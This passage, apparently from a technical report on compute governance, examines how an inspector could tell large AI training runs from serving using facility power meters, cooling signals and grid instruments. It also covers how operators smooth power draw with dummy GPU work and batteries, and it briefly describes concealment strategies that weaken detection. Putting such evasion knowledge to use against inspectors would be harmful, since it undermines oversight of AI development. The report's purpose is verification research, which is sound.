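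A training run does not wait for user requests. Mughees, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids*, write that large runs keep thousands of accelerators at or near rated power for several days to several months. They compare such a run, at hourly resolution, to a large, fairly constant industrial load. An hour contains 400 of the example run's nine-second steps, so the power cycle disappears from hourly averages, which stay at 94 MW day and night except during interruptions.

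A serving operation at the same site might draw 80 MW in the afternoon and 60 MW before dawn. The inspector could distinguish this from a constant 94 MW with even a cheap electricity meter, but would need several days of readings to be sure the pattern was daily, and at least a week to compare weekdays with a weekend. The example site could reach the proposed 10^24-operation limit within hours, so daily power curves are better for checking what a site has been doing than for stopping a prohibited run in time.

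### Three meanings of utilization

Heim and colleagues expected a large training run to have fairly constant utilization. People use that word for at least three quantities:

- **Chips allocated:** the share of chips that the operator has assigned to some job, whether or not they are doing anything
- **Chips busy:** the share of time in which a chip is running any program at all, which is what a GPU's own utilization reading usually means
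- **Arithmetic achieved:** the operations a chip performs, as a share of the most it could perform

Wang and colleagues' data show that a chip can draw close to its power limit while using little of its arithmetic capacity. One of their H200s served a 14-billion-parameter model with 32 requests in progress, and each round of 512-token answers took 5.2 seconds. At two operations per parameter for each token, that is about 9 × 10^13 operations per second, or 9% of the chip's peak, not counting the work of reading the prompts. Yet the H200s that served this model and a smaller one drew 625 W on average, or 89% of their limit. The operator had allocated the whole chip to this work, and it must have been busy nearly all the time.

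The example training run averages 94% of full power and achieves about 40% of peak arithmetic, more than four times the H200's share at nearly the same relative power. An inspector who assumed the same arithmetic per watt in serving as in training would greatly overestimate how much the serving chip was computing. Scher and Thiergart list power draw as a stand-in for utilization, which works reasonably well for busy chips but badly for estimating arithmetic, which a limit on operations depends on.

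The share of servers in use is also only a rough guide to power draw. In Vercellino and colleagues' simulations, at full utilization, meaning every server was running a job, the serving site drew 80% of its rated power and a site for training and fine-tuning drew about 73%. Memory can be underused too. *Harvest* (2026) cites an analysis of two weeks of data from a cloud provider's inference-only cluster, where GPUs used 43% of their memory on average and less than 29% in half of the readings.

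It isn't always clear which quantity a published figure describes. Mughees and colleagues write that accelerator utilization in large training runs often approaches 80%. They probably mean something closer to the share of time the accelerators are busy, or to their power draw, since 80% of peak arithmetic would be twice what the example run achieves.

### Flat demand and spare capacity

A service with users around the world could have fairly flat demand. Suppose it serves three regions eight hours apart, and each region's demand swings smoothly by 40% above and below its average every day. The swings cancel if the regions send equal numbers of requests, but if they send 50%, 30% and 20% of the total, overall demand still varies by about 11% above and below its average. Power could vary less, because extra requests add little to the power draw of a chip that is already working.

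Distance limits how far an operator can take this. Vercellino and colleagues note that operators commonly put serving sites close to users to keep response times short, so the load at an individual site may swing widely with local demand even when the worldwide load doesn't. Distance matters less for requests that take minutes to answer, since the network adds only a fraction of a second.

Chips cost nearly as much idle as working, so operators also have a strong reason to fill the quiet hours with jobs that can wait, such as batch generation. The offline and online tests on H100s reached the same 2.8 kW, which suggests that night work could raise the load to its daytime level. The daily curve would then disappear from the power reading, though user traffic at the site boundary might still rise and fall.

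A shortage of chips also flattens a serving site's load. When Vercellino and colleagues' simulated serving site ran at 80% average utilization, its load was much flatter because it spent long periods at full capacity. It also failed to process about 15% of incoming requests. Few companies would choose to run a service that way, but one growing faster than its supply of chips might have little choice.

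For these reasons, a steady load is weak evidence of training. A pronounced daily cycle is somewhat stronger evidence that no single training run is using the whole site, since a company that has paid for 100,000 chips has little reason to slow its training every night.

### Many small training jobs

A daily cycle doesn't rule out training altogether. Vercellino and colleagues also simulated a 10 MW site that ran thousands of training and fine-tuning jobs a day, on schedules adapted from a Chinese laboratory, the Shanghai AI Lab. Its load tended to rise after 8 a.m. and peak after 4 p.m., because that was when people submitted work. The variation over the simulated year was larger than at the serving site:

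| Average share of servers occupied | Standard deviation of power at the serving site, as a share of its average | The same for the training site |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 23% | 36% |
| 40% | 28% | 45% |
| 60% | 28% | 40% |
| 80% | 20% | 30% |

In the table, the usual contrast between steady training and variable serving holds for one long training run but can reverse for a research cluster. This doesn't prove that small training jobs always vary more than serving, because the two sites differ in size and in the data behind their schedules. The training site's load also became steadier when the site was full. At 80% utilization, about three-quarters of the jobs had to wait in a queue, so another job could start whenever one finished.

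Splitting the work into many jobs also weakens the fast cycle. If the example site ran 100 independent jobs on 1,000 chips each, with the same relative power swing as the single run, the standard deviation of their total power would be about 1.2 MW instead of 12 MW. That is only about 2.8 times the 0.43 MW estimated earlier for independent serving replicas.

### How much a job's duration reveals

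Scher and Thiergart's table lists the use of thousands of chips for many days as a sign of training. A popular service can use as many chips for years, though the operator will replace the model from time to time. Long use alone is therefore weak evidence of the type of workload, and very long use may even suggest serving, because training runs eventually end.

How a workload starts and ends may reveal more. A single training run takes up and releases all its chips at once, so power changes sharply at both ends. An inference service usually adds and removes replicas as demand changes. But an operator with a backlog can start another run within hours of the last one, and a company launching a new model may start thousands of serving replicas on the same day. The inspector could easily mistake either event for the other.

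Duration is more useful for estimating how large a training run could be. At the example run's average rate, reaching 10^24 operations takes about 29,000 chip-days, meaning the number of chips multiplied by the number of days:

| Chips in the run | Time to reach 10^24 operations |
|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7 hours |
| 10,000 | 3 days |
| 4,100 | 1 week |
| 1,000 | 29 days |

A 1,000-chip job that stopped after three days would have performed only a tenth of the permitted operations, even if it was training. This calculation helps rule out common, harmless jobs, such as Vercellino and colleagues' fine-tuning run on 16 servers, which finished in half an hour. But it needs an estimate of how much arithmetic the chips performed, and several short jobs can continue the same training if each starts from the last one's checkpoint. An inspector would therefore have to add up the chip-days of jobs that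 might be related.

### Heat as a delayed copy of the power signal

Nearly all the electricity that a chip uses turns into heat. The cooling system therefore carries a second record of the workload, but the heat has to warm metal and coolant on its way out, which delays the record and smooths it. Engineers often describe this with a first-order filter:

τ × dQ/dt = P − Q

P is the chips' electrical power, Q is the rate at which heat leaves through the cooling system, and τ is the time constant, which measures how slowly the system responds. If the chips suddenly switched off, Q would fall to 37% of its old value after one time constant and to 5% after three. If the power swings regularly f times per second, the swing in heat is smaller by a factor of

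√(1 + (2πfτ)²)

In a loop of well-mixed water, the time constant is roughly the mass of the water divided by the mass that flows past each second. To carry away 100 MW with a temperature rise of 10 °C, the example site would need to pump about 2,400 kg of water per second. If the loop held 430 tonnes, the time constant would be three minutes. These are illustrative values, but they show what a cooling sensor could detect:

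| Change at the example site | Change in power | Change in heat | Change in the temperature of the returning water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main line of the nine-second training cycle | 11 MW | 0.09 MW | 0.009 °C |
| All chips fall to near idle for one minute | 75 MW | 21 MW | 2.1 °C |
| All chips fall to near idle for ten minutes | 75 MW | 72 MW | 7.2 °C |
| Daily serving cycle between 60 and 80 MW | 10 MW around the average | 10 MW | 1 °C |

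The cooling system preserves long pauses and keeps the daily cycle almost unchanged, delaying it by three minutes. But it makes the training cycle about 126 times smaller, leaving a temperature swing of less than a hundredth of a degree, which would probably be too small to distinguish from the effects of pumps, valves and the weather.

A sensor closer to the chips would pick up more of the variation, because less metal and water separates them. With a time constant of ten seconds, which might suit the coolant leaving a single rack, about 14% of the nine-second cycle's swing would remain. A one-second cycle would still shrink to less than 2%. If the inspector can reach the rack, a power meter is better for finding the cadence.

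Li and colleagues apply the same kind of filter to electrical power, with time constants of 0.5 to 5 seconds, to simulate the equipment between a serving fleet and the grid. They expect cooling to add a slowly changing component to the site's load, but they don't measure it.

### What cooling measurements could add

Cooling also uses electricity, which can mislead an inspector who only has a meter at the grid connection. Power usage effectiveness, or PUE, is the energy a facility uses divided by the energy that reaches its computing equipment. Mughees and colleagues calculate that at a PUE of 1.1 to 1.2, cooling and other overheads take 9 to 17% of the facility's energy. If the computing equipment draws 100 MW, that is an extra 10 to 20 MW.

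Suppose the overhead is 10 MW on a cool night and 20 MW on a hot afternoon, while a training run keeps the computing equipment at a constant 100 MW. The site's total would rise from 110 to 120 MW every afternoon, at about the time a service would be busy, so an inspector could mistake the effect of the weather for user demand. A separate meter on the cooling plant would solve most of this problem, and where that isn't possible, a record of the outdoor temperature would help. Wilkins and colleagues' simulation can't show the effect because it assumes a constant PUE, and they acknowledge that it leaves out changes caused by the weather.

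Coolant temperature measures heat more directly, provided the inspector also knows the flow rate. Many cooling systems speed up their pumps when the chips work harder to keep the temperature steady, so the temperature could barely change while the heat doubled. With both temperature and flow rate, the inspector can estimate the chips' total power without relying on the electrical meters. This would be a useful check at a site with its own generators, where a utility's meter records only part of the supply.

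Water use is a much coarser signal. A site that removed all 100 MW of heat by evaporation would lose roughly 3,500 tonnes of water a day. The amount per megawatt depends on the weather and the type of cooling, and a site with dry coolers may evaporate hardly any. Daily readings could show that a site had shut down or become much busier, but they would not distinguish training from serving much better than an electricity bill does.

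An inspector can take thermal images without entering the site. They could show which buildings or cooling units are giving off heat, and whether a supposedly idle hall is in use. A single image can't show how heat output changes over time. Repeated images from before dawn and from the afternoon could reveal a strong daily cycle, but the inspector would have to correct for changes in sunlight, wind and air temperature between those hours.

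## Detecting a training run with one power meter

A steady load is only weak evidence of training, so an inspector with a single facility meter has to rely mainly on the rhythm of the training steps. Kimpson and colleagues built a detector for that rhythm and tested it on simulated meter readings. When the operator did not try to hide the training, the detector found at least 96% of runs from five minutes of readings, with a 1% false-alarm rate. The detector would be cheap to install, but its accuracy at a real data center is unknown.

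### Two hypotheses about one facility

Suppose an operator declares that a facility is serving a model. The null hypothesis is that the declaration is true, and the alternative is that a large training run has replaced the serving. In both cases, the main workload gets 90% of the peak power, and four small training runs and four fine-tuning jobs share the other 10%. The small jobs also produce weak cycles in the power draw, so the detector can't raise an alarm every time it finds a cycle.

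For the training runs, Kimpson and colleagues used Ko and Zhu's model with an added drift in the cadence. They had no such model for serving, so they wrote one with four parts:

- a constant load at 50% of peak power
- random fluctuations from decode, spread between 0.1 and 4 Hz, with a standard deviation of 40% of peak power
- a slow rise and fall in the size of those fluctuations, to represent uneven work among the experts of a mixture-of-experts model
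- prefill pulses that last 0.1 seconds and arrive at random, about once every 12 seconds

At the example site, the decode fluctuations would have a standard deviation of 40 MW, compared with the 0.43 MW estimated earlier for independent replicas.

### Why a drifting cadence defeats a simple test

Computing the spectrum of the readings can reveal a rhythm as one peak far above the rest, but this method misses many runs whose cadence drifts. Kimpson and colleagues used a test called a matched filter, which divides the highest peak between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz by the median of the whole spectrum. It detected 98% of runs without drift, 59% of runs with a drift of 0.1 Hz (standard deviation), and 23% of runs with a drift of 0.4 Hz.

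The test fails because it assumes that the spectral line stays at one frequency. It computes the spectrum from 51-second segments, which gives frequency bins about 0.02 Hz wide. A steady cadence puts most of its power into one or two bins. If the cadence varies by 0.1 Hz in either direction, the same power spreads over about ten bins, and the peak drops toward the background level.

Another standard method, the multitaper F-test, never detected more than 3% of runs, even without drift. It needs a rhythm that stays in phase for the full five minutes, and the 10% random variation between steps is enough to prevent that.

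For a run with a cadence of 1 Hz, a drift of 0.1 Hz is a 10% change in speed, which hardware problems can cause but daily temperature changes cannot. The simple test might therefore work only when the hardware is running normally. Kimpson and colleagues also tested drifts as large as 1.5 Hz, but that is more than the cadence of most of their runs, so those results are better read as a stress test.

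### How the line tracker works

A line tracker follows the cadence as it moves. Engineers developed it for passive sonar, and physicists later used it to search for gravitational waves. The method has four steps.

1. **Make a spectrogram.** The tracker subtracts the average power from a 300-second recording and cuts the rest into 16-second frames. Each frame starts eight seconds after the previous one, which gives 36 overlapping frames. It then computes a spectrum for each frame. Between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz, each spectrum has 23 bins, spaced 0.0625 Hz apart.
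2. **Normalize each frame.** The tracker divides the power in each bin by the median of the 23 bins and takes the natural logarithm. The result, L, is 0 for a typical bin and about 2.3 for a bin with ten times the median power. A general rise or fall in the fluctuations changes all the bins together, so it doesn't look like a line.
3. **Find the best path.** A path picks one bin in each frame. It earns the value of L in every bin it visits and pays a penalty whenever it changes frequency.
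4. **Compare the score with a threshold.** If the best path scores above the threshold, the tracker raises an alarm.

The score is

V = (1/N) × max [ Σ L(j, kⱼ) − λ × Σ |kⱼ − kⱼ₋₁| ]

N is the number of frames, kⱼ is the bin that the path occupies in frame j, and λ is the penalty per bin, which Kimpson and colleagues set to 1. The maximum is over all possible paths.

Suppose the training line is ten times as strong as the median and moves up by one bin. A path that follows it incurs a single penalty of 1 and still gains 2.3 in every frame. A path that stays in the old bin avoids the penalty but gains roughly nothing from then on. Following the line therefore gives a higher score, as long as the line is strong and moves by no more than about one bin per frame. In random noise, the strongest bin jumps around from frame to frame, so a path that followed it would lose much of its gain to penalties.

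The tracker uses the Viterbi algorithm to find the best of about 10^49 possible paths with fewer than 20,000 comparisons. For each bin in each frame, it keeps only the best path that ends there. Any other path to that bin can be dropped because it has the same possible continuations and would stay worse.

No formula gives the scores that serving alone would produce, so Kimpson and colleagues simulated many serving traces and set the threshold at the score that only 1% of them exceeded, about 0.91. A path that never changed frequency would reach this threshold if its bins had about 2.5 times the median power. In one of their examples, serving scored 0.73.

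The tracker detected every run with a drift of up to 0.4 Hz, 99% at 0.8 Hz and 96% at 1.5 Hz. For comparison, Kimpson and colleagues computed a nearly optimal test that was given the average spectra of both simulated workloads in advance. That test detected every run at every drift, so not having those spectra lowered the tracker's detection rate by at most four percentage points.

These rates come from 200 simulated recordings of each kind. A 1% false-alarm rate therefore means two recordings caused false alarms, and the true rate could easily be 2 or 3%.

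### How fast the meter must be

Kimpson and colleagues also varied the simulated meter. The tracker needed at least two readings per second, each averaging power over no more than half a second.

The first limit comes from the sampling theorem. As with the Texas oscillation, a cycle faster than half the reading rate appears at a false, lower frequency. At two readings per second, the cutoff is 1 Hz. The simulated runs had cadences of 0.5 to 1.5 Hz, so half of them were above it. But a cadence of 1.3 Hz appears at 0.7 Hz, which is inside the search band, and the tracker follows this false line as well as a true one.

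With one reading per second, a cadence of 0.9 Hz appears at 0.1 Hz, outside the search band. Only cadences between 0.5 and 0.7 Hz or between 1.3 and 1.5 Hz appear inside it. These make up 40% of the range, close to the 33% of runs that the tracker detected.

Relying on false frequencies is risky because unrelated oscillations also fold into the search band. An anti-alias filter prevents this by removing fast cycles before the meter takes its readings. The meter then needs about 3.4 readings per second to cover the whole search band. In the question-and-answer document *PMU Adequacy for Monitoring Data Center Oscillations*, Chatterjee (2026) agrees with an engineer who wanted a wider margin in practice, with four readings per cycle instead of two. That would require about seven readings per second, so ten with a good filter seems a sensible specification.

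The second limit comes from averaging. A reading that averages over one second always contains exactly one full cycle of a 1 Hz rhythm, so every reading comes out the same and the rhythm disappears. In general, averaging over τ seconds multiplies the size of a cycle with frequency f by

|sin(πfτ) / (πfτ)|

| Cadence | Share of the cycle left after a 0.5-second average | After a 1-second average |
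|---|---|---|
| 0.11 Hz (the nine-second example run) | 99% | 98% |
| 0.5 Hz | 90% | 64% |
| 1 Hz | 64% | 0% |
| 1.5 Hz | 30% | 21% |

With 20 readings per second, the tracker detected 94% of runs after half-second averaging but only 32% after one-second averaging. The averaging weakens both a line near 1 Hz and the background around it. But the tracker compares each bin with the median of the whole band, where lower frequencies keep most of their power, so the weakened line no longer stands out.

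Both limits apply to cadences around 1 Hz. A one-second average would hardly change the power signal from the example run with nine-second steps, and one reading per second would be fast enough to follow it. If the largest runs have steps of several seconds, a slower meter may be enough for them.

The equipment between the chips and the meter must also transmit the cycle, and Kimpson and colleagues assumed that it did. Cheerla reports that server power supplies limit the fastest changes in a facility's power to roughly 50 milliseconds, which would barely smooth a one-second cycle. According to Chatterjee, the transformers that connect instruments to high-voltage lines also have little effect at these frequencies. Batteries are a bigger concern because they can absorb the cycle before it reaches the meter. In the simulation, equipment that removed half of the swing near the cadence lowered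 the detection rate by at most two percentage points, but removing 90% or more at 1.0 to 1.2 Hz lowered it to between 45% and 63%.

### Meters that are already installed

Many data centers already have several power meters, and the grid company usually has its own where the site connects to the grid. Chatterjee and colleagues reviewed the grid instruments, but their aim was to protect the grid, not to find training runs.

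| Meter | Usual output | Can it follow a training cadence? |
|---|---|---|
| Billing meter | Energy totals, typically every 15 minutes to an hour | No |
| Building-management system | Often one reading a minute or slower | No |
| Utility control system (SCADA) | One update every 1 to 5 seconds | Not near 1 Hz; perhaps for steps of several seconds |
| Synchrophasor unit | 30, 60 or 120 reports per second | Yes |
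| Point-on-wave recorder | Hundreds to tens of thousands of samples per second | Yes, if it records continuously |

Billing data can show a daily pattern but not the training cycle. Utility control systems update more often, and could follow a nine-second training step with one update per second but not with one every five seconds.

Synchrophasor units suit the task best. They estimate the size and timing of the voltage and current waves, from which an inspector can calculate power. Their international standard has two classes. Certified units must measure oscillations accurately up to 2 Hz in the class built for speed and up to 5 Hz in the class built for accuracy, so either covers the tracker's search band. These limits drop at low reporting rates, and a unit in the faster class that sends only ten reports per second has to be accurate only up to 1 Hz. In one of Chatterjee and colleagues'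 tests, a synchrophasor unit and a waveform recorder gave essentially the same size for a 1 Hz oscillation.

Point-on-wave recorders store the electrical waveform, which is far more detail than the tracker needs. They usually save data only after a disturbance, and a regular training cycle may never trigger them. In a pilot study of continuous recording, Dominion collected 3.9 terabytes a day from 66 substations and needed several hours to move it to central servers. But an inspector could have the recorder calculate the power on site and keep only ten values per second, which is about 3.5 megabytes a day at four bytes per value.

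More of these instruments will probably be installed. In May 2026, NERC's alert *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026) asked grid owners to install recorders at large computing sites that record continuously at low resolution and at high resolution when triggered. Grid owners face no penalty if they don't, and the alert leaves the sampling rates to each site. It also asked grid planners to find out what each facility is used for, including the shares of AI training and inference if it has several uses. An inspector could then check the declared use against the readings.

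New limits on power swings may have a similar effect. Cheerla reports that the utility Southern Company caps a facility's oscillations at 10 MW between 0.1 and 5 Hz and evaluates them in steps of 0.1 Hz. Enforcing this rule requires a meter that could also record the spectral line from a training run.

### From five minutes to a whole run

A day contains 288 five-minute windows. At a false-alarm rate of 1% per window, a facility that only serves users would set off about three alarms a day by chance, so one alarm isn't enough to show that a facility is training a model. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combine the windows into a single decision, using a method that lets the inspector stop at any time.

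They first compare each window's score with the scores of 5,000 simulated windows of serving. The p-value is roughly the share of those windows that scored at least as high:

p = (1 + number of serving windows that scored at least as high) / 5,001

The test converts each window's p-value into a multiplier, e = 1 / (2√p), and multiplies these together as the windows come in. It flags the facility when the running product exceeds 1,000.

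The test works like a series of fair bets against the operator's declaration. If the facility is only serving, each multiplier averages about 1, so the inspector can't expect to gain by betting for longer. The chance that the product of the multipliers ever reaches 1,000 is then at most one in 1,000.

A window that scores higher than all 5,000 serving windows has a multiplier of about 35, so two of them are enough for a verdict after ten minutes. A window that barely passes the 1% threshold has a multiplier of 5, so a verdict takes five of them, or 25 minutes. An ordinary serving window, with a p-value of 0.5, multiplies the product by 0.7, so a product that rose by chance gradually shrinks.

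In 2,000 simulated days of serving, the test raised three false alarms, which is consistent with the intended rate. Deliberate concealment makes training harder to detect, but the strategy that best evaded the tracker needed 93% more computation to train a model equally well, and the test still detected 87% of such runs within a day.

The method assumes that false alarms in different windows are independent. That is reasonable for random noise but not for a machine that cycles all day. If a pump or a power controller causes a false alarm in one window, it will probably cause another in the next, and the product will pass 1,000 within the hour. Longer observation corrects errors due to chance, but not errors due to a wrong assumption about what serving looks like.

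### How much depends on the simulation

The main weakness of these results is that every trace comes from a model. Kimpson and colleagues acknowledge this and plan to repeat the study with measurements from many GPUs. Their measurements on a single A100 GPU helped little because one chip has no others to wait for, so its training cycle changed a draw of about 370 W by only a few watts.

The serving half of the model has not yet been checked against measurements. Its most important assumption is that the power draw of serving has no regular cycle. The size of the fluctuations matters less, and Kimpson and colleagues set it high to make the test harder.

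This choice may be less cautious than it looks, because the tracker scores a line by its height above the median, not by its amplitude in megawatts. At a large site, the replicas' fluctuations mostly cancel, so the background could be quiet enough for a small periodic load to stand out, even if the simulated noise would have buried it. An inspector could also require a minimum amplitude. A minimum of 1 MW would leave a wide margin for the example run, whose first line has an amplitude of 11 MW.

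Kimpson and colleagues also tested three other decision rules on a larger set of features from each trace, and all three separated simulated training from simulated serving perfectly. These results probably reflect how different the two simulation models are more than how easy the task would be at a real facility.

In practice, an inspector would have to set the threshold from readings taken while the facility was known not to be training. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026), which used a current probe on a single H200 GPU, shows how much false alarms can depend on the choice of readings. Kimpson fitted a detector to recordings of declared work so that it would flag anything unfamiliar. When he left prefill out of the recordings, the detector flagged all prefill. When he used only about four minutes of decode from one day, it flagged 29% of the decode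 on other days. A detector fitted to several days of recordings covering every declared workload flagged 0.6% of decode on a later test day. These results come from one small model on one chip, and a facility with many models and changing traffic is unlikely to be easier to calibrate.

Another problem is that the search band leaves out the example run's main line. The band includes the third harmonic and several weaker ones, but they are less than two bins apart, so they would partly blur together and raise the median, which lowers the score. Kimpson and colleagues didn't test whether the tracker can find such a run.

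An inspector could extend the band to lower frequencies by using longer frames. A 16-second frame holds 16 steps of a run at 1 Hz, but fewer than two of the example run's nine-second steps. To fit 16 of those steps into each frame and keep the same number of frames in each window, the inspector would need 144-second frames and 45-minute windows. The example run takes about seven hours to reach the proposed limit of 10^24 operations, which leaves time for nine windows. However, the tracker would follow changes in cadence more slowly, and fluctuations from cooling equipment are more common at these low frequencies.

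### Periodic work that is not training

The tracker detects a rhythm, and other work can have one too. Kimpson and colleagues simulated five loads that don't train a model:

- training steps that discard their result
- gradient calculations with no optimizer update
- a non-AI program that repeats a similar cycle
- a power controller that switches back and forth
- serving whose requests arrive in regular pulses

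All of their decision rules classified at least 97% of the traces from each load as training. This shows that no analysis of a power meter's readings can tell training from other work with the same power pattern, but it doesn't show how common such work is. The researchers made the first three loads by changing the simulated training trace slightly or not at all, so the high scores were almost guaranteed. The regular pulses would require users all over the site to send their requests at the same time, about once a second, which seems unlikely for an ordinary chat service.

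The power controller is a more realistic concern. On the A100, Kimpson and colleagues measured an oscillation between 0.31 and 0.45 Hz that came from the chip's power management and appeared whenever the load varied. Controllers on different chips should be unsynchronized, so their combined oscillation would grow much more slowly with site size than a training line does. But serving fluctuations from independent replicas grow just as slowly, so the controllers' oscillation might still stand out against them.

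Gravitational-wave researchers have the same problem with noise from their own instruments, and they keep lists of known spectral lines to ignore. An inspector could make such a list for each facility, but would need access to the hardware. Some serving could also have a rhythm like training's, particularly on chips that only run prefill or that process a large batch of requests offline.

Even a correct alarm doesn't show how large the training run is. This matters because fine-tuning and small training runs may be allowed, and they produce lines too. The amount of computation is hard to estimate from the energy used, because the energy per operation depends on the number format, the data and the chip's voltage. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculated how much undeclared computation a power record could fail to rule out. For A100 chips, the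 worst case was 116% of all the work the machine could have done in the declared number format. The figure can exceed 100% because the chips run faster in some formats. It fell to about 6% only under the strictest extra conditions, such as letting the inspector rerun the declared work and compare the energy used.

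## Batteries and software that smooth the power draw

A facility meter can detect a training run only if the run's power cycle reaches the meter. Operators have good reasons to smooth out the cycle before then, because fast swings in demand can damage generators and violate the terms of a grid connection. They can reduce the swings by giving the chips extra work, by putting capacitors or batteries in the racks, or by installing a large battery for the whole site. Which meters can still detect the cycle depends on where the smoothing happens.

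### Why operators flatten the cycle

Generators have to match demand from moment to moment, but they change their output slowly. Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues (2026), in *Active Filter Design for Buffering Datacenter-Scale Power Fluctuations from Training AI*, show a power trace from a 40 MW training cluster whose load fell at up to 193.7 MW per second when a fault stopped the job. A 200 MW gas turbine built for balancing the grid may be able to change its output by only 0.5 MW per second. Bashir, Sherwood and colleagues (2026), in *From Barrier to Bridge*, explain that grids have relied for a century on customers acting independently. For example, air conditioners all run during a heatwave, but their compressors don't all switch on in the same second.

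Repeated swings can also wear out a generator. The shaft that joins a turbine to its generator twists slightly under load, and it twists much more if the load changes at one of the shaft's natural frequencies. The Energy Systems Integration Group (ESIG, 2026) simulated this in *Large Load Performance Requirements*, using a training load that oscillated by about 200 MW at 1 Hz and 50 MW at 14 Hz. The shaft of a nearby generator had a natural frequency of 14 Hz, and its torque grew to four times the rated value, which could damage the shaft or force the generator to disconnect. Metal fatigue depends on the number of cycles, and ESIG's sample fatigue curve levels off at around 10 million cycles. A 14 Hz oscillation reaches that count in just over eight days, and large training runs often last longer.

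A flatter load also makes better use of a grid connection. The example run draws 100 MW while it computes but averages 94 MW. With perfect smoothing, the operator could power about 6,400 more accelerators without exceeding 100 MW.

### Limits on power variation

Southern Company, a utility in the southeastern United States, has one of the most specific limits. Cheerla reports a 2.5 MW cap between 5 and 55 Hz, in addition to the 10 MW cap between 0.1 and 5 Hz. According to Fuller (2026), in *Emerging Performance Requirements from a Utility Perspective*, the company uses two bands because power can swing back and forth between parts of the grid at the lower frequencies, while the higher ones can twist turbine shafts.

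If the 10 MW cap refers to amplitude, the example run's 11 MW line exceeds it only slightly. An operator who did the minimum to comply would still leave a line of nearly 10 MW, more than 20 times the 0.43 MW estimated earlier for independent serving replicas. A site ten times as large would have to remove about 91% of its line, but could still leave 10 MW. The cap alone therefore wouldn't hide training from a meter at the grid connection, although some smoothing methods remove much more than the cap requires.

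Grid companies also limit how fast a load can ramp up or down. Zahedi, Zamani and Anilkumar (2025), in *Best Practices for Large Load Interconnections*, report Southern Company's limit, and ESIG lists the others:

| Grid company | Ramp limit | Time for the example site to fall by 75 MW, to near idle |
|---|---|---|
| Alberta Electric System Operator | 10 MW per minute | 7.5 minutes |
| Southern Company | 20 MW per minute | 3.8 minutes |
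| American Transmission Company | 0.5 MW per second for changes above 50 MW | 2.5 minutes |
| Fingrid (Finland) | At most 50 MW per minute | 1.5 minutes |
| Energinet (Denmark) | 60 MW per minute | 1.3 minutes |

These limits probably apply to starts, stops and other slow changes. If Southern Company applied its limit of 20 MW per minute to every training step, power could swing by only 1.5 MW in a nine-second cycle, which would make its 10 MW cap pointless.

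The United States has no national limit on power swings yet. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) explains that the May 2026 alert followed sudden load reductions and significant oscillations that left grid operators little or no time to respond. The alert only requires grid companies to acknowledge it and report what they have done. None of its seven recommended actions sets a numerical limit on power swings, but NERC asks planners to collect each facility's expected maximum ramp rate. It also asks them to review a facility again when its owner changes it to a significantly different use, such as from cryptocurrency mining to AI training. If planners treated a change from serving to training the same way, an inspector would have a record of it. Cheerla reports that NERC's board adopted its first reliability standards for large computing loads in October 2026, but they are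 not yet enforceable.

### How much energy storage needs to absorb

To hide a drop in power, storage has to take in the energy that the chips stop using, then return it when they start working again. The amount is the size of the drop multiplied by its duration:

| Event at the example site | Energy to absorb | Per accelerator |
|---|---|---|
| 30 MW dip for one second | 30 MJ (8 kWh) | 300 J |
| 30 MW dip for 1.8 seconds, as in the example run | 54 MJ (15 kWh) | 540 J |
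| 30 MW dip for one minute | 1,800 MJ (500 kWh) | 18,000 J |
| 75 MW drop, spread out at 20 MW per minute | 8,400 MJ (2,300 kWh) | 84,000 J |
| 75 MW drop, hidden completely for ten minutes | 45,000 MJ (12,500 kWh) | 450,000 J |

To smooth the one-second dip, storage has to absorb about as much energy as a small household uses in a day, but at 30 MW. Smoothing the ten-minute stall takes 1,500 times as much energy. An operator can therefore hide the training cycle with fairly little storage, but long stalls will probably still show up as slow ramps.

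### Extra work on the chips

The simplest way to prevent a dip in power is to keep the chips busy while they wait for the network. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta did this at a 150 MW data center with 83,000 Nvidia GB200 GPUs. A small program runs constantly on every GPU and performs matrix arithmetic whose results nobody uses. It times its own instructions. If they slow down, the training job must need the same arithmetic units, so the program stops using them.

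This dummy work can draw nearly 800 W per GPU, and it slows training by less than 3%. Engineers turn it on with a single software setting. Ardestani and colleagues report that the dummy work completely removed the training pulses across a region-scale cluster. They also considered starting it only when power dropped, but the data center's power monitoring was too slow.

This is the strongest evidence that an operator can remove the cycle at full scale, though a power trace that looks flat can still contain a weak spectral line. If dummy work at the example site missed its power target by 50 W per chip, the site's power would still swing by 5 MW, and the first spectral line would be about 1.9 MW. That line could still stand out against the fluctuations of independent serving replicas.

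Dummy work needs no new hardware, but it wastes electricity. At the example site, it would raise average power from 94 to 100 MW, which would cost about $5 million a year at 10 cents per kWh. It also leaves no room for more accelerators under the same limit.

*Grid Integration of AI Data Centers* (2026) describes Nvidia firmware that raises power gradually when a job starts and has a "power burner" mode that keeps power from falling too fast when the job ends. These controls make the power changes at the start and end of a training run look more like those of an inference service adding or removing replicas.

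### Capacitors and batteries in the rack

Nvidia's GB300 rack has capacitors close to the GPUs that charge when power use is low and discharge during bursts. According to *A Theory of Probabilistic Power Provisioning for Data Centers* (2026), they store about 65 J per GPU and lower the average peak demand on the grid by about 30%. But 65 J would cover the example run's 300 W drop for only about 0.2 seconds. *EasyRider* states that the capacitors handle changes lasting up to 60 milliseconds and the platform relies on power caps and dummy work for anything longer. With the capacitors alone, a meter would still record most of a one-second dip.

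Batteries can cover longer dips. *EasyRider* describes a design by Choukse and colleagues in which software controls when rack batteries discharge, with help from power caps and dummy work. According to *EasyRider*, a rack's monitoring can take up to a second to detect a change, by which time it is too late to do most of the smoothing. The *EasyRider* team has a reason to criticize this design because it has a competing one, but Meta's engineers ran into the same problem.

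*EasyRider* puts a battery and an electrical filter between each rack and the rest of the building. Its circuits respond directly to changes in current, so the smoothing doesn't depend on software. The team built a 10 kW prototype that kept changes in the power drawn from the grid below 10% of the rack's rated power per second. The parts cost $3,500, or 35 cents per watt. At that rate, parts for the example site's accelerators would cost $35 million. In a test on an old two-GPU server, the prototype used 19% less energy than smoothing the power with dummy work. The team estimates that the batteries would last about 10 to 60 years, depending on how deep and frequent the power swings are.

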